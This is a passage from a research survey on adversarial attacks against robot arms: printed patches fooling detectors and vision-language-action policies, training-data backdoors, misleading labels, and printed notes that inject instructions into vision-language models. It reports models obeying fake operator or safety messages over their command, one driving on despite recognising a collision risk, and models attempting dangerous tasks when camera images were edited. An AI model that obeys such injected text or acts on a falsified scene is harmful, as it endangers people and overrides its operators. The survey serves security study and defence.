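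*Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (2022) shows the value of such a control. In its physical tests, a computed patch on toy cars made the detector report the wrong kind of object 95.9% of the time. A patch of random pixels, equal in size and shape, did so only 3.7% of the time, so the pattern itself was clearly responsible. However, these percentages come from frames in short videos, and no robot acted on the detections.

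For the untargeted attack on the arm, the lack of a control without the patch probably doesn't change the conclusion, since a robot that normally dropped or missed 90% of its cards is unlikely to have been demonstrated at a conference. The control matters more for the hand strikes, because the person's fingers are on the card, centimetres from where the gripper should close, and an ordinary error could make the gripper hit them. If the gripper caught a hand in one unpatched attempt out of ten, five or more strikes in 20 would still happen by chance about 4% of the time, so coincidence is unlikely but can't be ruled out.

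There is also some reason to expect ordinary errors around hands. In *Quality-focused Active Adversarial Policy for Safe Grasping in Human-Robot Interaction*, Li, Beuran and Chong (2025) warn that learned grasping systems tend to treat a human hand, and whatever lies next to it, as something to pick up. Their warning concerns networks that will grasp any object. It may apply less to the card picker, because its detector had been trained to find cards.

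The study also assumes an attacker with white-box access. This may be more plausible than it sounds, since the paper's reference list links to a public code repository for the business-card robot, but an attacker would also need the trained parameters. Jia and colleagues also fitted the patch to this cell, using training images with backgrounds similar to the real one. They estimate that a short video would give an attacker enough images, so a visitor with a phone could collect them.

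The researchers name two limits of their test. They did not disguise the patch, so a colleague might well question the strange coloured square on a business card. The robot also had no filter to recognise hands and keep the gripper away from them. They expect that such a filter could weaken the attack, though it would help only where hands need protecting. In the bracket cell, it might protect the worker's fingers without stopping the arm from putting small brackets in the large box.

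The attack also ended with the grip. In another version of the paper, Jia and colleagues mention later steps that they did not attack, such as placing the card in a set location for scanning. A real cell may detect the error during those steps, for instance when the scanner finds no card.

### Newer work on detectors

A patch that fools one detector may not fool another. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) notes that attacks on YOLOv2 do not transfer well to YOLOv3, partly because YOLOv3 is better at detecting small objects. A plant that replaces its detector may therefore disable an existing patch without knowing it, though this protection lasts only until the attacker obtains the new model.

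Printing can also weaken a patch. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports tests of standard patches, computed digitally and then applied physically, against YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, another common detector. The targets were a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant. Average confidence in the targets was still 0.88 in one set of tests and 0.93 in the other, and the lowest value was 0.58, for a cup. With a cut-off of 0.3, the detector would still have reported every object. The card-picker results look unusually good by comparison, perhaps because Jia and colleagues tailored their patch to one cell and one type of object.

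Other researchers have had more success in realistic surroundings. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) describes attacks in a mock shop without staff, where patches made the camera system miss goods, detect goods that weren't there or mistake one product for another. A shop shelf resembles a parts tray in some ways, since fixed cameras watch a limited range of objects that strangers are free to handle. The study also introduces a measure of attack success based on the detector's bounding boxes, intended to capture the practical effect better than a count of wrong labels.

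There is much more evidence on detectors now than in 2022. *PADetBench* (2025), a benchmark of physical attacks on object detectors, covers more than 8,000 evaluations. But a detector evaluation measures only the detector's output, and in the card picker that output still had to pass a confidence check and a two-second wait before anything moved. Some patch research has turned to robots that learn motions directly from images, and Liu and colleagues report that their printed patches disrupted such a robot outside simulation.

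### Later tests on real arms

A search of work from 2024 to 2026 found no repeat of the card-picker experiment on another industrial arm and no test of a printed patch against a bin-picking cell's detector. The search may have missed one, but the 40 attempts in 2022 appear to be the only test of this kind so far. The closest later tests on real arms used backdoors, which require the attacker to tamper with the training data first.

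In *Shortcut-enhanced Multimodal Backdoor Attack in Vision-guided Robot Grasping*, Li, Gao and Chong (2025) used an xArm 5 with a fixed depth camera pointed down at the objects. Their network scores each pixel for how good a grip would be there, without identifying the objects, and the arm goes to the pixel with the highest score. After training on tampered images, the network gave its highest scores to a printed square, so the arm reached for the square before anything else.

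The researchers fixed the square to a wooden cube and took their hands away before the arm arrived, so the measured trials show misdirected grips, not injuries. They also ran the arm without the trigger. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* also reports runs without the trigger, in tests of learned policies on a FANUC arm and an xArm 6 that used everyday workshop objects as triggers.

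| Arm and task | Method | Normal task, no patch or trigger | Attack's goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR10e, card picking | Printed patch | Not reported | 5 of 20 hand strikes |
| xArm 5, single objects | Backdoor | 185 of 200 | 137 of 200 |
| xArm 5, cluttered piles | Backdoor | 139 of 200 | 163 of 200 |
| FANUC LR Mate 200iD, two tasks | Backdoor | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| xArm 6, two tasks | Backdoor | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

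The 2022 study has no equivalent of the third column. With no attacker involved, the xArm 5 failed about 30% of its grips on cluttered piles, so a high failure rate in such a cell wouldn't by itself indicate an attack. The arm grasped the trigger more reliably than it grasped ordinary objects. The effect on single objects was uneven, as the arm went for the trigger over a glue stick 17 times out of 20 but over a toy strawberry only five times. The trigger also worked poorly when the square was tilted far away from the camera.

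These results can't replace a repeat of the patch test, because a patch attacker faces a network that nobody has tampered with. Li and colleagues found that a network trained without tampered data still preferred the square 26.5% of the time on stored images, averaged over the whole course of training. Most of that preference came from the early stages, and it faded as the network became good at its real task. This suggests that a cell with a poorly trained network could be easier to distract, even with a simple printed shape.

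*Quality-focused Active Adversarial Policy*, which shares two authors with the xArm 5 study, uses the patch to protect people. The software finds the person's hand in each frame and overlays a computed pattern on it, in the image only. The pattern lowers the quality scores of objects around the hand, and the software sets the hand's own score to zero, so the arm picks something farther away and doesn't have to make an emergency stop. Li and colleagues tested this on a real collaborative arm. Unlike the hand filter that the card picker lacked, this method also steers the gripper away from objects near the fingers. A follow-up, *Multimodal Adversarial Quality Policy for Safe Grasping* (2026), extends the method to depth images. Neither method would have let the card picker do its job safely, because the object it has to grasp is in the person's hand.

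## Can placed patterns and objects mislead robots that learn motions directly from images?

The patches on the cards worked by making the card picker's detector output the wrong card location. Some newer robots instead run a visuomotor policy, a neural network that turns camera images into motions without outputting object locations. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are policies of this kind. An attacker can design a pattern to change the robot's motion directly, without choosing a false object for it to detect.

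In simulation, the most effective patterns make a robot fail on every run. Real arms facing a printed pattern or a patterned object have failed in roughly 43% to 92% of attempts, but those figures include failures that would have happened anyway. The real-arm tests also generally did not include a trial with a plain sheet of paper, which can itself disrupt a learned policy.

### Aiming at the motion

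Much of this research builds on *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, which studies OpenVLA, a publicly available VLA. At each step, OpenVLA takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs seven numbers: three small changes in the gripper's position, three in its rotation, and one that opens or closes it. For each change, it divides the permitted range into 256 bins and picks one, much as an image classifier picks a label.

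Causing any wrong label, the usual goal of attacks on classifiers, is a poor goal here because the neighbouring bin commands almost the same motion. If the permitted range runs from −1 to 1 and the correct value is 0.3, picking the next bin changes the command by less than 0.01, which hardly affects the arm. The researchers therefore designed one type of patch to push the output towards the end of the range farther from the correct value. In this example that is −1, which sends the arm the opposite way. A second type turned the gripper's direction of travel away from the intended one. A third, targeted type held some of the seven numbers at a chosen value, such as zero, so that the arm stopped moving along an axis.

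Errors can also build up. A detector that makes a mistake in one frame may recover in the next, but a wrong motion leaves the arm in the wrong place, and the policy has to continue from there.

The researchers tested their patches on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks in four groups of ten. OpenVLA failed 23.5% of runs with no patch, 28.3% with a patch of random noise and up to 100% with a computed patch. It also failed more than 99% of runs with a simpler patch, computed to produce any wrong bin, so the more elaborate goal made little difference in this test. The goal mattered more when the researchers computed the patch on a version of the model trained on real photographs and tested it on versions trained for LIBERO. Those versions failed about 79% of runs with the simple patch and 100% with the best elaborate one. The paper calls this setup "physical" because of the photographs,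 but these runs also took place in simulation.

Some of the seven numbers are more useful to an attacker than others. Holding any one of the position changes at zero made over 99% of runs fail, but holding one particular rotation at zero made 68% fail, probably because many tasks don't need that rotation.

The researchers also tested the patch on a real UR10e, the same model of arm as the card picker, with a fixed webcam. Over 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects, they report an attack success rate above 43%, but they give no failure rate for the arm without the patch. The paper's introduction also describes the 43% as a rise in failures rather than the total failure rate. If it is the total, and the real arm normally failed as often as the simulated one, the patch caused only about 20 percentage points of it.

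Some of the patches looked like the joints of a robot arm. The researchers suspect this is because the models learn from a narrow range of robots filmed from a few angles. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) offers some support. It compares the network's internal features with and without such a patch and finds an effect like adding another robot to the picture, which it calls a "phantom robot". So an attack aimed only at the robot's motion may also create a false object that the attacker never chose.

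### Working from the start of a run

To make those first patches, an attacker needed the model's internals and recordings of complete runs. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker only the first 10 to 40 images of a run that could last 220 to 520 steps. They call this attacker's access "gray-box", meaning that the attacker can query the model and use the internal information needed to compute a patch, but can't change the model or the robot's controller. For an outsider, this access is hardly easier to get than white-box access.

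The internal information includes attention maps, which show how strongly the network links each word of the instruction to each region of the image. The method uses these maps to find an influential place for the patch. It then computes a pattern intended to shift the link for a word such as "bowl" from the bowl to another part of the image and to bend the gripper's path sharply. In simulation, the predicted direction of motion mostly changed by 30° to 60° in the first image after the patch appeared.

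OpenVLA failed an average of 81% of simulated runs when the attack used 30 images, and 59% when it used ten. These figures include failures that would have happened without a patch. Tasks with short, tightly constrained movements were harder to disrupt because the robot could correct small deviations before the end.

Wang and colleagues also ran OpenVLA on a real ROKAE xMate ER7 Pro arm with an overhead camera. They printed an 18 cm square patch and fixed it to a rigid support so that it roughly faced the lens. One task was to put a bottle of ranch dressing into a pot, and the other was to move a toy tiger from a red bowl to a grey one. Each condition had 50 trials. The patch reduced the success rate from 72% to 12% in the first task and from 58% to 8% in the second.

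This is the strongest evidence from a real arm so far, because Wang and colleagues report the normal success rates and ran enough trials to rule out chance. But they report no trials with a blank sheet or a random pattern on the same support. A large sheet in an influential part of the image might lower the success rate a good deal whatever is printed on it.

The researchers needed less than a minute on a data-centre processor to compute a patch, but printing and placing it would probably take too long to affect the run that an attacker had watched. At the bracket cell, the attacker could use the patch on a later run instead, because the cell repeats the same job all day and each run starts much like the last.

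### Choosing the wrong action

A square of coloured noise on a bench attracts attention. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) made less conspicuous patches with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in small steps. They added some noise to an ordinary picture and had the model restore it, steering each step towards an image that would produce a chosen action, such as standing still or moving forward.

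With white-box access, Han and colleagues used the model's gradients to adjust the patch. With black-box access, they tried many variants of the patch and tracked which ones brought the predicted action closer to the target. Their default was about 200,000 queries per patch. A visitor could not make that many at the bench, so even a black-box attacker would need extended access to the model or a copy of it.

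In LIBERO, the altered picture made OpenVLA fail all runs when the attacker had white-box access and 86% with black-box access. OpenVLA failed 39.5% of runs with the unaltered picture and 23.5% with no patch, so even an ordinary picture in view may make a robot fail a fair number of tasks. However, the no-patch figures match those from the earlier OpenVLA study in all four groups of tasks, so Han and colleagues may have reused them instead of running the model again. If so, part of the gap could come from differences between the two set-ups. For π0-FAST, another VLA, failure rates were 14.5% without a patch, 20.8% with the unaltered picture and 100% with the altered one under either kind of access.

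A failed task doesn't show that the robot did what the attacker wanted, so Han and colleagues also measured the share of steps in which OpenVLA performed the attacker's chosen action, which was to stand still. It averaged 82% with the white-box patch, 67% with the black-box patch and 25% without a patch, since a robot sometimes stands still anyway. The comparison left out the unaltered picture, so it doesn't quite support their conclusion that the altered patch, and not just the presence of a patch, caused the freezing.

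They then tested the printed patch on a real Franka arm placing a slice of bread in a basket. The arm finished the task with no patch in view. It stopped when they put the patch in front of the fixed camera, resumed when they took it away, and stopped again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the sheet caused the stops, but they don't report the number of trials or show a test with an ordinary picture.

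Freezing the arm would stop the line in the bracket cell, but an attacker who wanted small brackets in the large box would need to make the arm pick up the wrong object. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) tested an attack closer to this. An SO-101 arm was told to pick up a toy bee, while a printed patch on the wall was meant to make it pick up a watch instead. It took the watch in 8 of 15 trials. Without a patch, it picked up the bee in all 15 trials when told to, and the watch in 14 of 15 when told to do that. A patch made with a simpler method succeeded in 4 of 15 trials. With so few trials, the difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why the arm took the watch eight times, since it always picked up the bee when there was no patch.

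### Surviving the printer and the moving camera

A pattern computed for one exact image may depend on tiny differences in colour that a printer can't reproduce, or on an angle that the camera never sees again. To avoid this, the attacker averages over many simulated versions of the scene:

p* = the pattern p that minimises the average of L(t(p)) over all t

Here t is a random change in viewpoint, distance or brightness, and L measures how far the robot's response is from the error the attacker wants. This method is called expectation over transformation. Suppose one pattern misleads the robot in every straight-on image but in only 20% of tilted ones, while another misleads it in 70% of both. If the two views are equally common, the averages are 60% and 70%, so the second pattern is better. Averaging favours features that work in many conditions, which are more likely to remain after printing.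 *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), for example, varies the position, skew and rotation of its patch.

When a flat sheet tilts away from the camera, the image records less of its detail, and averaging can't restore what is lost. At a tilt of φ, the sheet's apparent area shrinks roughly in proportion to cos φ. At 60° it covers half as much of the image as it did when it faced the lens, and at 80° about 17%. A wrist camera may start above a sheet on the bench and then approach a bracket from the side, where the sheet appears as a thin strip.

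*Beyond the Patch* replaces the sheet with a solid object covered in a computed pattern. Part of the object faces the camera from almost any side, so its visible area changes less than a sheet's. Because the distance to the camera also varies, the pattern needs broad shapes that remain visible from far away and fine detail for close views.

The simulated robot in this study was a floating gripper with a wrist camera. Its policy had learned to reach a can of tomato soup, and an attacker with white-box access placed a patterned mustard bottle nearby. The researchers used only starting positions from which the policy could normally succeed. For comparison, they used the same method to compute a flat pattern for the top of a thin block. Nearly face-on, the flat pattern attracted the gripper in 73% of runs and the bottle in 78%. At 40° to 50° the figures were 31% and 60%, and beyond 70° they were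 11% and 34%. The bottle's advantage was larger at steeper angles, but its own success rate beyond 70° was less than half its rate nearly face-on.

With a wrist camera, the attacker also has to keep the object in view. A pattern meant only to disturb the motion made the policy fail in 15% of runs, compared with 82% for the pattern that attracted the gripper. Once a disturbed arm had turned away, the object left the picture and the policy recovered. For the card picker, sending the arm to a chosen place was much harder than causing any error, but a wrist camera can reverse this because an arm that moves towards the object keeps it in view.

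The weaker pattern drew the gripper to the bottle in almost none of the runs. Although it was not intended as a control, it shows that a strange-looking bottle was not enough by itself to attract the arm.

The researchers then placed patterned cubes and cylinders in front of a real Fetch robot, with 30 trials for each combination of object and setting. The gripper went to the patterned object in 50% to 73% of trials, compared with 72% to 76% in simulation. They counted a trial as a success if the gripper came within 10 cm of the object, even if it didn't grasp anything. In the bracket tray, a circle of that radius could contain several parts. In one of the two settings, the success rate stayed at 50% to 57% under steady dim or bright light but fell to 37% when the light changed during the run. The rate was 43% when 40% to 70% of the object was hidden.

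The study does not report how often the real robot reached its correct target without the patterned object, or what happened with a plain cube or cylinder.

### One pattern for several policies

The mustard bottle's pattern also worked fairly well on other networks, as long as they had learned the same task. It attracted the gripper in 79% of runs on the network used to compute it and in 57% to 71% of runs on three others.

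Liu and colleagues tested a broader kind of transfer. They computed a patch on FastWAM, a world action model, meaning a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change. They then used the patch unchanged against two other world action models and two VLAs. The patch was a 25 cm square placed under an object the robot had to handle. In 400 simulated runs per policy and condition, the four attacked policies completed an average of 96.7% of tasks with no patch, 85.5% with a random patch and 37.9% with the better of two computed patches.

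Since the random patch had the same size and position, most of this drop must come from the pattern itself. The result for FastWAM was less clear. Its success rate fell from 95.5% to 62.3% with the random patch and to 32.5% with the computed one, so over half of the drop occurred even with a random pattern.

An attacker can also use the same patch to choose which object the robot mishandles. In the six tasks with two movable objects, Liu and colleagues moved the patch from under the first object to under the second. Across the five policies, the robot completed the task in only 7 of 300 runs. In 265 of the 293 failures, it still handled the first object correctly. In the bracket cell, someone who slid a patterned mat from one part to another might be able to choose which part the arm failed to move, but not what the arm did instead.

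However, all five policies worked in the same simulated scenes, and patches transferred less well in other tests. Liu and colleagues adapted the method from *When Robots Obey the Patch* to FastWAM, and the four target policies still had an average success rate of 68% with the resulting patch in view. When Han and colleagues tried that method against π0-FAST, the robot failed in 26% of runs, only slightly more than the 21% with an ordinary picture in view. The method behind the SO-101 attack succeeded at most 12% of the time when patches made for one variant of a VLA were used on another, although it tries to make the robot carry out a different task, which is harder than making it fail.

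An attacker who can't test a pattern on the real policy therefore has little idea how well it will work, unless the plant uses a publicly available model.

### From simulation to real arms

The table shows the percentage of runs in which the robot completed its original task. For papers with several patches, the figure is for the strongest one. A dash means the paper gives no such figure.

| Setting and access | Pattern and robot or policy | No pattern | Random or plain pattern | Computed pattern |
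|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, white-box | Patch aimed at the motion, OpenVLA | 76.5 | 71.7 | 0 |
| Simulation, white-box | Natural-looking patch, OpenVLA | 76.5 | 60.5 | 0 |
| Simulation, white-box | Natural-looking patch, π0-FAST | 85.5 | 79.2 | 0 |
| Simulation, white-box | Solid object, wrist-camera policy | About 100, by choice of starts | – | 18.2 |
| Simulation, white-box | Patch under an object, FastWAM | 95.5 | 62.3 | 32.5 |
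| Simulation, grey-box | Patch from the start of a run, OpenVLA | – | – | 19.0 |
| Simulation, black-box | Natural-looking patch, OpenVLA | 76.5 | 60.5 | 14.0 |
| Simulation, black-box | Natural-looking patch, π0-FAST | 85.5 | 79.2 | 0 |
| Simulation, black-box | Solid object, three other networks | – | – | 22 to 30 |
| Simulation, black-box | Patch under an object, four other policies | 96.7 | 85.5 | 37.9 |
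| Real arm, white-box | Patch aimed at the motion, UR10e | – | – | Below 57 |
| Real arm, white-box | Solid object, Fetch | – | – | 23 to 40 |
| Real arm, white-box | Patch that redirects the task, SO-101 | 100 | – | At most 47 |
| Real arm, grey-box | Patch from the start of a run, ROKAE, two tasks | 72 and 58 | – | 12 and 8 |

The UR10e figure is correct only if the reported 43% is the total failure rate. The SO-101 figure is based on 15 trials. The arm took the watch in eight of them, so it took the bee in at most seven. The table has no black-box result from a real arm because Liu and colleagues give no success rates for their printed patches in the main paper.

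Robots differ in how often they fail without an attack, so the attacked rates alone can mislead. A fairer measure is the share of normally successful runs that the pattern spoils:

loss = (c − a) / c

where c is the success rate without a pattern and a is the rate with it. For the two ROKAE tasks, this gives (72 − 12) / 72 = 83% and (58 − 8) / 58 = 86%. Nobody can calculate it for the UR10e or Fetch tests, because c is missing.

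The attacks were usually weaker on real robots than in simulation. The failure rate on the UR10e fell from 100% to about 43%, and the patterned objects attracted the real Fetch gripper less often than the simulated one. The ROKAE arm, however, failed more often in reality, at rates of 88% and 92% against an average of 81% in simulation. This is probably partly because the tasks were different and the real arm was already unreliable. The patch also directly faced a fixed camera, so it avoided the steep angles that a wrist camera would have produced.

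The simulations show fairly clearly that the computed patterns do more than an ordinary obstruction would, because in each comparison in the table the computed pattern did considerably more damage than the random or plain one. The table has no such comparisons for real arms. Failures can also have ordinary causes other than clutter. *When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which image noise and changes in brightness reduced a VLA's accuracy.

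The position of a sheet can matter more than the pattern on it. FastWAM completed 73% to 86% of its tasks when Liu and colleagues put their computed patch at three other places on the table, away from the object, but only 62% when they put a random pattern under the object.

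## Can written words or a falsified view mislead a general-purpose model that controls an arm?

Many newer robots use models that have learned from text as well as images, and an attacker may be able to mislead these models with ordinary words instead of a computed pattern that means nothing to a person. In a typographic attack, a written label causes the robot to misidentify an object, so it performs the requested task on the wrong one. In physical prompt injection, the robot treats a sentence in view as an instruction, so it may perform the wrong task even if it identifies every object correctly.

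Written words and falsified views have both misled such models in tests, but the two tests closest to a workcell had no moving arm. In one, a sticker led a simulated household robot to pick the wrong thing in 40 of 59 runs. In the other, printed notes on a sorting bench changed the plans of three models in 5% to 29% of trials. Real arms did move in some later experiments, but there the researchers gave the dangerous instructions themselves and, in some trials, also edited the camera images.

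### How a label can outweigh an object

Robots that accept free-form requests often identify objects with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text from the web, or with something similar. CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for a phrase. Training pulled the two lists together for an image and its own text and pushed them apart for mismatched pairs, so images and phrases now share one space. The software compares an image embedding v with a phrase embedding t by the angle between them:

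s = (v · t) / (|v| |t|)

The score s is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The software can find a mug without first being trained on mugs. It crops each object out of the camera image, scores every crop against a phrase such as "a photo of a mug" and picks the crop with the highest score.

The weakness comes from the same design, because the image network responds to writing as well as to shapes. A crop that contains the printed name of an object can score about as well as a crop of the object. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) cites research that traced this to a few components late in the image network, which pass on the content of the writing. It also cites a benchmark of handwritten labels in which 99 models lost an average of 26 percentage points of accuracy. Individual losses ranged from under 3 points to 66, so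 a plant can't judge its own model by the average. OpenVLA, the robot policy in many of the patch tests, uses a successor to CLIP that shares the weakness.

The detector in the bracket cell would probably ignore a written label, because it knows only a fixed list of parts and has no network for processing phrases. That would change if the plant replaced the detector with a model that lets operators type in the name of a new part.

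### A sticker in a simulated home

Iranmanesh and Liu tested the effect of written words on a simulated household robot that had to find an object, pick it up and carry it to a given place. The robot's original detector doesn't respond to writing, so they added CLIP to decide which object was the target. They argue that other robots that take free-form requests have a similar design. As a check, they first fooled one of those robots, which only navigates.

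The software accepted an object as the target if its score passed 0.28. Without an attack, other objects scored 0.17 to 0.25 and the real target scored 0.28 to 0.30. According to Iranmanesh and Liu, a sticker with the target's name on it scores in the same narrow range as the target, so no cut-off can separate the two.

In each run, the researchers put one sticker on a flat surface nearer to the robot's starting point than the real object was, facing the direction from which they expected the robot to approach. The robot picked the wrong thing in 40 of 59 runs (68%). In 37 of those it picked the sticker itself. In the other three it picked a knife in front of the sticker, because the writing showed in the background of the cropped image.

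The error can also persist after the object leaves the camera's view, because the robot stores each label in a 3D map made of 5 cm cubes and its planner relies on the map without checking the object again. In several runs the robot detected the sticker, explored for some seconds and then came back for it because of the stored label.

It is harder to judge what a real robot would have done, because the simulator lets the robot pick up anything within reach and doesn't model contact. A real gripper could hardly lift a sticker off a table. Most of these runs would probably have ended with a missing object, though the three involving knives would have been dangerous. The researchers took the 59 runs from a set of 1,199 and excluded the rest because the robot failed them without any attack. Of the 59, the robot had completed only ten in full without an attack, and in the other 49 it had failed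 at the last step, putting the object down.

The researchers didn't test a sticker with an unrelated word, which would have shown how much the name itself mattered. They conclude that in the 19 runs where the robot ignored the sticker, the sticker's score never passed the cut-off because of the viewing angle, an obstruction or a poor crop.

Two existing methods make CLIP less sensitive to printed text. One disables the components that carry information about the text, and the other adds a learned prefix to each object's name. Iranmanesh and Liu note that both reduce the errors without eliminating them. They also propose requiring several views before storing a label, treating any crop that contains print as suspect, and classifying the object again just before the grasp, but they tested none of these defences. Classifying again might have helped little in these runs, because the sticker was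 still in view when the robot picked up the object and the same classifier could easily have given the same answer.

### Sentences that pass for instructions

A vision-language model (VLM) that plans a robot's steps from a command and a camera image must infer from context whether text in the image is an instruction or just part of the scene.

*AuthGuard-R* (2026), which proposes a defence for robots controlled by language models, lists speech, web pages, the robot's memory and messages from other software agents as routes of attack besides the camera. It cites attacks that use false but plausible warnings to keep a robot stopped or distracted. Such a warning may be enough for someone who only wants to halt the bracket line.

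Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested signs against drones and vehicles, not arms. They used only the target model's responses to search for effective words and the best colours, size and position. They assume the attacker also knows the robot's task and its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model.

In a test on a small robotic vehicle, another vehicle blocked its path, so the correct command was to stop. With no sign in view, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrongly chose to drive on in 4% of cases. With a printed sign on the obstacle it did so in 88%, and with the sign to one side in 93%. The figures for InternVL, an open model, were 17%, 54% and 42%. The no-attack case had no sign, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of having a sign there, but a blank sheet seems unlikely to explain so large a change. GPT-4o's written reasoning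 mentioned the risk of a collision and then gave the sign as grounds for going ahead. The model had evidently detected the obstacle, so this was a different failure from mistaking one object for another.

A sign's wording mattered more than its appearance. When GPT-4o had to choose a landing site for a simulated drone, signs with an optimised appearance but poorly chosen words succeeded 6% of the time. Signs with well-chosen words in a plain style succeeded 26% of the time, and signs with both well-chosen words and an optimised appearance succeeded 73% of the time. Signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, so a guard who reads only English might overlook one.

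Burbano and colleagues doubt that simple defences can protect robots in public places. A self-driving car can't ignore all writing, because people at roadworks direct traffic with signs, and it can't check the identity of everyone who might hold one up. But they accept that such defences can work in highly constrained settings, and a workcell is such a setting. The bracket cell gets its instructions from a few known people through a known screen, so it doesn't need to follow written instructions that appear in its camera's view.

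### Printed notes on a sorting bench

The test closest to the bracket cell comes from the Singapore University of Technology and Design. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) placed plastic fruit and vegetables and three coloured baskets beside a Kinova arm and photographed them from above. They gave each photograph to a VLM with a command, such as to put a fruit in the blue basket. The model returned an item, a basket, a list of steps and a short reason. The arm never moved, so the study measures changes in the plans but doesn't show what a controller would have done with them.

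They used 20 printed notes and one neutral note, three arrangements of the bench and three versions of the command. They ran each combination ten times on each of the three models, for a total of 5,670 trials. An attack succeeded only if the model chose the item and basket that the note was meant to make it choose. The table gives the success rates, averaged over the three versions of the command.

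| Type of note | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | Qwen3-VL-32B (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label marking a place | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New sorting rule | 6.7% | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| False message from the system, an operator or a safety authority | 72.2% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| Contradiction of the command | 29.1% | 34.9% | 7.3% |
| All 20 notes | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Neutral note | 0% | 0% | 0% |

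The neutral note is a useful control because it shows that a printed sheet on the bench did not cause these errors by itself. The overall rates are less useful because they depend on which notes the researchers chose. A real attacker would use the most successful note, which averaged 80% across the three models.

The zeros for labels may be misleading. Every note lay in the same place on the table, below the row of baskets, so a label marking a collection point wasn't attached to any basket. A label stuck to the wrong basket would be a fairer test and closer to the stickers in the simulated home.

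The overall attack success rate was higher when the command spelled out the whole sorting rule, at 32% for GPT-4o and 41% for Gemini, compared with 19% and 21% for the simplest command. Notes that set a new rule worked only when the command also contained a rule. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that an explicit rule gives the note something to overwrite. This is a problem for the bracket cell, whose command, "large ones on the left, small ones on the right", is an explicit rule.

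The 5,670 trials are weaker evidence than the same number of independent trials would be. The researchers set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so ten repeats with the same photograph and command are likely to agree. The arrangement of the bench also made little difference. The main variation came from 20 notes and three commands, which make 60 combinations for each model. All three models are also older than those other researchers used to control real arms a month later, and newer models may respond differently.

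### Did the models notice the notes?

In 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks, the model gave a written reason that referred to the note. Samarakoon and colleagues call this "conscious" compliance. Such a reason shows that the model could read the note and gave it priority over the command, but it doesn't prove awareness.

They attribute Qwen's low rate mainly to inattention, and write that whenever its reasoning mentioned a note, the model complied. If so, a larger or brighter note might defeat it. But this conflicts with another of their figures, which is that Qwen explicitly rejected the note in 20.2% of failed attacks. There were 1,710 of those, so it rejected about 345 notes and followed 90. The same calculation for all three models gives the share of mentioned notes that each one followed:

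| Model | Mentioned and followed | Mentioned and rejected | Share followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 485 | about 147 | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 529 | about 376 | 58% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | about 90 | about 345 | 21% |

Qwen mentioned fewer notes than the other models, but it rejected most of those it mentioned, so inattention is only part of the explanation. The counts come from a keyword search of the reasons the models gave, so they may include some errors.

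### Defences against notes

Samarakoon and colleagues repeated the attacks with three defences in turn. The table shows how often the notes still succeeded.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Standing instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second check of the plan by the same model | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
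| Covering all text in the image | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The standing instruction adds almost no overhead and nearly solved the problem for Gemini, but GPT-4o still followed two of the notes every time the command stated a rule. The instruction is also just text, so a model can still follow the note instead.

For the second check, the researchers sent the image, the command and the proposed plan to the same model again and asked whether the plan followed the command. Because the image includes the note, the note can mislead this check too. Most of the remaining failures involved notes written as safety messages or as orders from an authority. A check that doesn't use the image would avoid being misled by the note. For example, if the command specifies the blue basket and the plan specifies the red one, a few lines of ordinary code can detect the mismatch, but they can't verify that the chosen item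 is a fruit.

Covering the text worked best, with no successful attacks in 5,400 trials. Software searched each photograph for writing and painted over it before the model received the image. This protection depends on the software finding the writing, and the notes in the study were plain print in a fixed place. Handwriting or unusual lettering might get past the search. The researchers want the defences tested against notes that an attacker has optimised.

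None of the defences made the models worse at sorting when the note was neutral, but this task didn't require reading. In the bracket cell, covering text would do little harm if a barcode scanner reads the tray labels separately. It would be a worse choice for an arm that handles chemicals, because the covered label may be the only visible sign that a bottle is dangerous.

### Does a refusal depend on seeing the hazard?

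General-purpose models often refuse dangerous requests in conversation. But when one controls an arm, the danger may come from the scene rather than the request. For example, pouring two liquids together is harmless if both are water but can be dangerous if they react.

Robocurve's experiment with the doll disguised as an apple was part of RoboSpoof, a November 2026 test of how much refusals depend on the camera image. Five models that handle images and text each controlled a pair of real arms while the researchers told them to do five dangerous things, such as stabbing the object on the table. In some trials the models received the original video, in others the researchers blurred the hazard, and in the rest they edited it to look harmless. ASCII gives these totals:

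| Camera image | Trials | Attempts at the dangerous task |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 | 81 (27%) |
| Blurred | 300 | 263 (88%) |
| Edited to look harmless | 300 | 291 (97%) |

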